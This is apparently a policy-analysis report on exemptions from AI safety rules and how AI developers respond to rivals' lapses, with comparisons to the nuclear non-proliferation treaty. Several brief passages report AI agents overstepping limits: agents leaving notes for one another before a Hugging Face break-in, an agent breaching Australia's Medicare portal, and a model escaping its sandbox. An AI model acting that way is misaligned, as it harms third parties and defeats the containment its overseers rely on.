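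A second experiment, with 3,200 adults in January 2022, tested whether the US government could restore approval by responding to the charge. In the election story, approval did not recover when the government dismissed the charge, claimed to be defending democracy or promised to do better. In the refugee story, admitting the problem and describing improvements recovered 11 points of approval, and pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees recovered eight.

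The experiments measured what Americans thought of their own government, so they don't directly show whether other governments comply, but they are relevant to enforcement. If voters in a powerful country stop supporting sanctions, a government thinking of breaking a rule has less to fear, even if it has no opinion about fairness. In the compliance condition, this would reduce the expected penalty, pF. A ten-point fall in support might not stop a determined president, but it could matter when sanctions are already controversial. A government that has excluded its own armed forces from its AI law would be open to this kind of countercharge, based on similar and recent conduct, if it criticised another country's military AI.

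### Breaking a treaty, staying out and refusing to strengthen it

Outright violations have the weakest connection to unequal rules. Few members of the NPT have sought nuclear weapons, and those that did had strong security motives. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and the IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Both governments have complained of double standards, but both also regard the United States as a military threat, so we cannot conclude from their complaints that they would have complied under equal rules.

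Unequal rules are a somewhat more plausible explanation for why states stay out of the treaty. India has long rejected it as discriminatory. But the only other nuclear-armed states that have never joined are Pakistan and Israel, and all three have had dangerous neighbours, which could also explain why they stayed out. The waiver gave outsiders another reason not to join, because it showed that a country could gain access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.

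The evidence is strongest that governments refuse to accept stricter rules when others are exempt. At the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2010 review conference, the 118 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement protested that India, a non-member, had received more benefits than members. They tried to restrict nuclear sales to India and to protect their own freedom to produce nuclear fuel. The final document called on members to respect each country's choices about nuclear fuel, which Squassoni interprets as criticism of efforts to make them give up uranium enrichment. When asked in 2009 whether it would sign the nuclear test ban if India did, Pakistan cited "new realities" and said it was not considering signing. It also hardened its opposition to talks on ending the production of bomb material.

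Governments had other reasons for these refusals. Enrichment is valuable, and Pakistan had complained for more than a decade that a production ban would lock in India's larger stocks. South Korea might have sought American permission to reprocess nuclear fuel even without the Indian precedent. A government can cite an exemption to argue for something it already wanted, and the exemption may make that argument more successful.

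In May 2026, the treaty's members failed for the third review conference running to agree on a final document, and the conference president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the immediate dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, so the failure is not clear evidence that the treaty's inequality is wrecking it. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, a single regional issue also caused each of the deadlocks in 2015 and 2022. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia in 2022, so the exempt states did much of the obstructing themselves.

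Unequal treatment still played a part in 2026. Iran and some other states objected that two nuclear-armed countries, the United States and Israel, had attacked inspected facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, although they had expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference.

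When others are exempt, governments, like the American electroplaters, seem more willing to keep existing commitments than to take on new ones. If governments treat AI agreements the same way, an exemption would do the most harm to an agreement that starts weak and depends on later meetings to add inspections. Including strict inspections from the start would avoid that problem, but it would give more governments a reason not to join.

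## Who is exempt from AI safety rules today?

Governments that write AI rules have mostly exempted their own armed forces, much as the states that drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed themselves to keep nuclear weapons. Some laws also exempt small developers, older models, or models that companies use only internally. In the United States, much depends on what officials decide about individual companies.

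### Armed forces, security services and police

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" that uses them. A private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is therefore exempt, as is the army. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. Both reasons concern who should regulate military AI, not whether it is safer than civilian AI.

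The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. A system with both military and civilian purposes has to comply, and so does a military system that is later used by a police force or a hospital. The clause also covers only AI systems, while frontier developers' main duties concern general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry still has to assess the model's risks. The exclusion therefore helps governments and specialist arms companies much more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

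Other public authorities have smaller privileges. Police, migration and border agencies must register many of their high-risk systems in an EU database, but in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. They also have to supply less information than others do.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty's scope because the organisation's founding statute excludes it. Each government can also choose to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or to address the risks from companies in another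 way. A government could use that choice to regulate its own developers lightly.

California's SB 53 contains a less obvious exemption for government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer assessing its model under the law can ignore possible harm from the US military's lawful use of it. The clause is probably there because a state has little power to regulate the federal government anyway.

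### Small developers and older models

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models. Only the large ones need a safety framework, and only they face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds and also exempts universities engaged in academic research.

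Lawmakers use computing power as a rough measure of danger, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Revenue measures how easily a company can afford to comply. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a model above the computing threshold and still not count as large. California's legislature recognised this kind of problem in the law's findings, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

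The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also add smaller models to this category. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and if the Commission agreed, it would be granting a discretionary waiver based on risk. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current American state law.

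These thresholds mostly exempt companies without much influence, and some of the most influential developers support them. Anthropic, for example, proposed rules to legislators that would apply only to the largest developers. But of the nine sets of rules that CSIS compared, Anthropic's was the only one without security measures, which surprised CSIS. A developer that helps to write a rule can benefit by leaving out a requirement for everyone, without needing an exemption for itself. CSIS cautions that companies may prefer light rules because they want the freedom to suit their precautions to their own products, not necessarily because they want to minimise safety.

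The EU's transition terms, by contrast, favour established companies. Developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, while models released after the 2025 date must comply from release. The usual reason for such terms is that companies need time to adapt and customers need to keep using what they have bought. The advantage is shrinking because developers replace their best models every few months, and the new models get no extra time.

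### Models that stay inside the company

Under the AI Act, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it puts the model on the market, and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before then. The preamble says the duties also should not apply to a company's own model used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But under the same passage, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer and a regulator could therefore cite this passage for opposite conclusions about whether the duties cover an unreleased frontier model that the developer uses for its own research.

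SB 53 is stricter about internal use. Large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and in the confidential quarterly summaries that Kwon and Casper examined. However, a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it offers the model to others, so a model used only inside the company never needs one.

Lawmakers presumably thought a model was unlikely to hurt outsiders who could not use it. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that argument. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another. Any developer can use the gap for internal models, but it benefits the leading companies most, because they have the most capable unreleased models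 and the computing power to run them at scale.

### A framework designed with developers

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Two months earlier Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

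The order also instructs officials to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thinks officials have favoured a competitor cannot sue under the order.

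Industry had influence both before and after the order was signed. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure was 30. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits. This is good evidence that the leading developers helped shape the framework, but weaker evidence that they set the threshold for which models it covers, because the order leaves that decision to the head of the NSA.

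Outsiders cannot tell who is exempt, because both the test and the threshold are secret. The framework is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. An official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government does not have to share everything that is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

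The same official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. Accounts differ on who attended its 4 August meeting with industry. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Small developers that were not invited had no way to find out whether the framework's terms favoured their larger competitors.

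According to people briefed on the framework, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and will probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think the reason for excluding open models is practical. A company like OpenAI controls its model's weights and release date, so the government can test the model first. This explains why officials would not try to review an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it, but not why they could not test it before release, when its developer still has the only copy.

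The exclusion benefits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Gao (2026), writing in Chinese for Yicai, reports that all three had campaigned against early restrictions on open models. They also had representatives at the August meeting. But the exclusion also covers the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba, which have no allies in the White House. One source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework works only for companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

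Some makers of open models are not sure that they benefit from being left out of the framework. They avoid a review, but Nolan reports that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, so the exclusion may not last.

The framework seems stricter than the state laws in one respect. While the government reviews a model, the developer's own employees would have only limited access to it, and detailed logs would record who used it. Few other rules restrict how a company uses its own unreleased model. But the review is voluntary, and the order expects it to take place in the period leading up to a planned release.

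### Deciding one release at a time

The government had begun to control releases before the framework existed. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the treasury secretary. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 government-approved partners. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without saying why. OpenAI released its model widely in July.

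Amazon's complaint was about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into bypassing its safety limits. Government and industry had no common standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials should act. A source told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

In both cases, officials decided which companies got access. More than 100 companies could use Mythos 5 while their competitors could not, and about 20 had early access to OpenAI's model, so the clearest beneficiaries were the developers' customers. For those companies, approval worked much like a discretionary waiver, although officials were not waiving an established safety rule, since they had imposed the restrictions themselves only weeks or days earlier.

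Outsiders cannot tell whether the government favoured OpenAI over Anthropic or was being cautious, because they do not know what criteria it used. Two facts could suggest favouritism. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. But OpenAI could not launch its model freely either, and its first list of partners was only about a fifth as long as the one Anthropic received for Mythos 5. The models may also have carried different risks. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic, Gao reports.

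The scheme is voluntary, and the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its model. But companies found the scheme less voluntary in practice. One senior executive called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk.

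Industry representatives also said they were afraid to press for clearer rules in case the government retaliated with export controls. This fear makes companies cooperate with officials' wishes, but those wishes can change from week to week. A company that cannot predict what officials will want has little reason to invest in meeting any particular standard. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought the government was probably overreacting.

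### The White House Accord

Companies had an even larger part in writing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

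Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The original text gave no dates. Stan lists the ones that the companies have since accepted:

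| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A published timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of the independent board committee (an aim only) |

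The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Accord also contains no penalties and creates no new legal requirements, although consumer protection law could still apply to a company that misled the public about keeping its promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

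No rule required Microsoft and Amazon to join the Accord, so they are not exempt from it in the way an army is exempt from the AI Act. But a signatory that spends heavily on audits could still lose business to a company that stayed out, just as it could if that company were exempt.

The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers that signed it could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her company sells such assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real, since a developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking.

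### A burden on one developer

Anthropic has also faced the opposite of an exemption, a burden its competitors have not faced. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions.

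Courts have reached opposite conclusions about two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

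Every developer that updates its models has some ability to influence them, so this argument does not by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government could reply that a supplier that has tried to limit military uses is more likely to interfere with those uses. Either way, the designation was not a penalty for breaking a safety rule. Other developers may have learned from it that insisting on their own limits can hurt their business. That would make them more obedient to officials but would not make their testing more thorough.

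### Proposals that would change who is exempt

The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court, according to CSIS. If the administration succeeded, every developer would be exempt from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so none would lose business to an exempt competitor. But the public might well see the change as a favour to a politically connected industry. Gao reports that OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state ones, while Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong.

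The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian agency. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors in the House of Representatives, argues that decisions should be made where people can see and question them. A public process could still grant exemptions, but they would be written down rather than secret, and competitors could challenge them.

Some proposals would create a much larger insider exemption. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development that would exempt only one international consortium. The consortium would be highly secure and focused on safety, and its member states would share the benefits. The paper argues that one closely guarded project should be less likely to lose control of a dangerous system than a dozen competing ones. But the consortium would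 keep its exemption because of its status, even if its own work turned out to be dangerous. Countries outside it would be in a similar position to non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that the consortium might admit them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that names no exempt developer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that the United States and China monitor training runs above one threshold, prohibit them above another, and restrict some kinds of research. Other countries would join later. Members of an Executive Council could change the agreement and verify compliance independently. The United States and China would have to stop along with everyone else, which removes the most obvious grievance against the nuclear treaty, but they would still have written the rules before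 other countries joined.

### Exemptions for risk and exemptions for status

One way to tell whether an exemption is based on risk or status is to ask whether the exempt party would lose it if its AI became more dangerous. A start-up takes on new duties when it trains a model large enough to cross California's computing threshold, but an army remains outside the AI Act even if it fields a more dangerous weapon.

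| Rule or decision | Who escapes | Which of the four cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Council of Europe treaty | Armed forces and security services | Written exemption | Status |
| SB 53's definition of risk | Lawful federal activity | Written exemption | Status |
| Computing thresholds | Developers of smaller models | Written, but not for insiders | Risk |
| Revenue thresholds | Developers that earn less | Written, but not for insiders | Ability to pay |
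| EU transition terms | Developers with older models | Written exemption | Status, until August 2027 |
| Internal use | Developers that keep a model to themselves | Written exemption | Risk, doubtful since July 2026 |
| US framework's exclusion of open models | American and Chinese open-weight developers | Written but unpublished | Practicality |
| Access lists of summer 2026 | Approved companies | Close to a discretionary waiver | Unknown |

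The table leaves out the Accord because it is a voluntary promise, which cannot exempt anyone. It also leaves out violations, punished or unpunished, because these require a finding that somebody broke a rule. California's lawsuit against OpenAI has not yet produced one, and developers who went back on voluntary commitments had no legal duty to keep them.

Exemptions for governments are the most closely tied to status, and lawmakers have openly defended them. Among companies, written exemptions mostly benefit the weaker ones. Leading developers have gained more from helping to draft rules and attending private meetings than from exemptions. A small competitor might resent these advantages as much as it would an exemption.

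### What the public thinks

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These answers don't show whether respondents thought the government favored some companies over others, since someone could think every developer is careless and still believe the government treats them all alike.

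No major poll appears to have asked people whether they think the government favours particular AI developers, or whether they know that laws such as the AI Act exclude the military. Pollsters could ask both questions cheaply, but they would learn more by first telling half of the respondents about an exemption, as Conti and Giustinelli did with the Cummings affair. Few people are likely to have an opinion about a clause they have never heard of.

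## How have AI developers reacted when others broke or escaped safety commitments?

Most of AI developers' safety promises are voluntary, so a company can usually drop one without breaking a law. Its rivals then have to decide whether to keep theirs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written something in advance about how they would respond to someone else's lapse, which electroplaters and governments seldom do.

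### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, under which it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) interpreted this as covering even models that OpenAI rates a "critical" risk, its highest level, and noted that the company had previously refused to release anything above "medium". The clause is probably still in force, since OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

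Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no such trigger. The company does consider rivals when judging whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept its security for a model's weights if it matches what others apply to similar models.

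Anthropic's approach is nearly the reverse. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a plan that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

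| Developer | What rivals do | What the company does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements | Confirm that the risks have changed, say so publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay "more protective" |
| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | May count the added risk of its own release as low | Weigh this with other factors, such as how well its own safeguards work |
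| Anthropic | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Lapses if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | All that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their precautions, delaying if necessary | Strong evidence about every one of them |
| Anthropic | One adopts a much better safeguard | Makes a significant effort to match it | Similar or lower cost, and no duty to delay |

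In Granovetter's terms, some of these thresholds are very high. If Anthropic has five rivals near the frontier and four of them take strong precautions, its duty to match them does not apply. One careless release is enough to activate OpenAI's clause. On paper, then, both companies resemble the member of the fragile group of six that complies only if all the others do.

In practice, developers have more latitude than that. OpenAI's clause allows a change but doesn't require one, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic's third scenario also requires only one rival to set a good example, so better practices could spread even if some developers stayed careless.

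### When a rival's lapse makes a safeguard useless

Google DeepMind's reasoning could lead a developer to conclude that its safeguard no longer achieves anything, even if the developer feels no resentment, has lost no business, still respects the rule and still believes in the danger.

Suppose six developers have models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each model's safeguards fail one time in ten, independently of the others, and an attacker tries all six. The attacker has a 47% chance of getting help from at least one (1 − 0.9⁶). If one developer removes its safeguards, the chance rises to 100%. If a second developer then does the same, the chance stays at 100%.

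This reasoning causes problems when several companies use it. Once two of the six have removed their safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, because the other's is still available. The risk would fall back to 47% if both restored their safeguards, but neither has a reason to go first. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender limits how far it could lower its safeguards, but the limit is weak if the offender is very careless.

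The argument also works only for misuse. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital's computers, it does just as much damage even if a competitor's agents are also badly contained. Google DeepMind partly respects this distinction. It lists rivals' weak safeguards as a factor in assessing the misuse of a released model, but leaves them out of the equivalent list for models that could accelerate AI research. It allows itself to match others' security in both cases.

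### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with one that promises less. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pausing development if it could not meet those safeguards.

Anthropic attributed the decision to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

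Anthropic described conditional compliance very plainly, but it did not accuse anyone of breaking a promise. It says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up a commitment because of what it expected others to do, unlike the people in Granovetter's example, who join a riot after seeing others riot. OpenAI's clause from the previous year gave Anthropic some grounds for that expectation, although Anthropic did not cite the clause as a reason.

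Anthropic announced the change itself, so its rivals and critics knew at once. No regulator could enforce the old promise, and the only sanction was criticism. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement describing Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers' complaints included the February decision, although the statement was mainly about Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it.

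Anthropic's two closest rivals did not visibly follow its retreat. Google DeepMind published its current framework on 17 April, less than two months later. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers it an improvement overall because it added a lower set of warning levels and a stronger security standard, though the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability. Google had probably begun the revision before February, so its timing is weak evidence that Anthropic's retreat made a rival more careful, but better evidence that the retreat did not start a rush to weaken commitments. OpenAI had less to withdraw because it had made its own requirements conditional ten months before Anthropic's retreat.

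Anthropic also now publishes risk reports, plans outside reviews of them, and will commission a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers. The company had replaced a promise that could delay its development by months with promises about disclosure, which are much easier to keep when rivals are moving fast.

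### The pause letter and late safety reports

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced it publicly in July. His conduct looks at first like a good example of an elite violation, and critics could reasonably suspect that he wanted the leading laboratories to pause while he caught up.

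But the letter was not binding, and Musk did not break its terms, because xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. The leading developers had also not paused in the weeks before journalists discovered his company, so they had enough reason to ignore the letter without his example.

xAI then fell behind on promises it had made itself. It was one of the companies that undertook at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August. In July it had launched its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Google was late too. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until April, and that August 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental.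 Neither company paid any penalty beyond the embarrassment.

Three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and the next day it published a new framework containing its escape clause. The timing could suggest that Google's lapse influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had no report because it was not a frontier model, and the company had probably started drafting the framework long before Google's lapse. In the framework, OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release.

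Grok 4's release became something closer to an example to avoid. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly condemned xAI for releasing the model without a safety report. xAI published one the following month. The researchers were speaking for themselves, and it is easy to criticise a competitor. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing reports on their own main models that summer, even though xAI had just shown that a company could skip one without being punished.

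### Two accusations against OpenAI

By 2026 some promises had legal force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as highly capable at hacking. The group said that this rating meant the framework required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It said that it did not think this model could do so, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

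The accusation was public from the start, but no finding or fine appears to have followed. A rival could conclude that California will not enforce the law strictly, which would lower the expected penalty for everyone. Or it could conclude that critics can use a precise promise against the company that made it, and respond by writing a vaguer framework, which would weaken safety without any further violations. Anthropic's new policy came out two weeks after the accusation and is less specific than the old one, but Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so fear of the statute is unlikely to explain the change.

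In the other case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tighter rules for AI.

The Medicare incident could only have weakened rivals' compliance that summer if word of it had leaked. By September, rivals had also known about the Hugging Face break-in for weeks, so there is no way to isolate the effect of the Medicare incident.

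### Do the scores move together?

If non-compliance spread easily between companies, their records should converge as careful companies became more careless. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere tested something close to this when they scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. On the promise to secure model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

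A spread that wide suggests companies differ for reasons of their own. But the researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a zero for security may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. They also scored each company only once, so the scores cannot show whether one company's decline preceded another's.

The number of published frameworks shows a rough upward trend. In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation organisation METR, later listed twelve, including xAI's. Several large companies published theirs around February 2025, the deadline agreed at Seoul, so the shared deadline probably influenced them more than imitation did. No company withdrew its framework because others missed the deadline.

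The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all improved between its reports of December 2024 and December 2025, while xAI and Meta stayed near the bottom. The institute changed its criteria between editions, so small differences mean little. But the leading developers' grades did not fall towards those of the lowest-ranked, in a year when xAI and Google published safety documents late.

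These measures mostly give credit for documents, so a developer that published a better framework every year would score higher each time even if its testing became less thorough.

### Contagion, competition or a change of mind

Developers have often loosened rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. Anthropic, for example, has justified several changes by its view of the risk or the practicality of the work. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the capability level it had chosen was not dangerous enough to need them. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard need not protect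 against sophisticated insiders.

Outsiders may doubt these reasons, since all three changes also saved Anthropic effort. But if the company had made any of them a week after a rival's lapse, outsiders could easily have mistakenly concluded that it was following the rival's example.

When companies do mention rivals, they write about competition and the total risk to society, and hardly at all about fairness. The clearest example is Anthropic's first scenario, in which the company promises to delay a dangerous model for as long as it has a significant lead. That condition makes sense only if the company is worried about falling behind its competitors. If it were driven by resentment of careless rivals, its lead would make no difference, because they would be just as careless either way.

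The stated reasons could still be incomplete. A company that wanted to drop a commitment because it had become expensive would have reason to blame its competitors instead, since that explanation is more respectable. Researchers would need internal records showing whether managers proposed the change before or after they learned of a rival's conduct.

### OpenAI slows down first

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits none of the simple accounts of contagion. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

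One company had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if others did, but it stopped some of its work without waiting for others to stop theirs. It did so because of an accident of its own, which had probably changed its view of the danger. No rival is known to have paused in response. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though agreement could be hard to reach.

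OpenAI was under pressure from former researchers' warnings and from resignations when it slowed the training of its next model. Demand for its new GPT-6 Astra model had also left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That shortage may have made slowing down less painful than usual.

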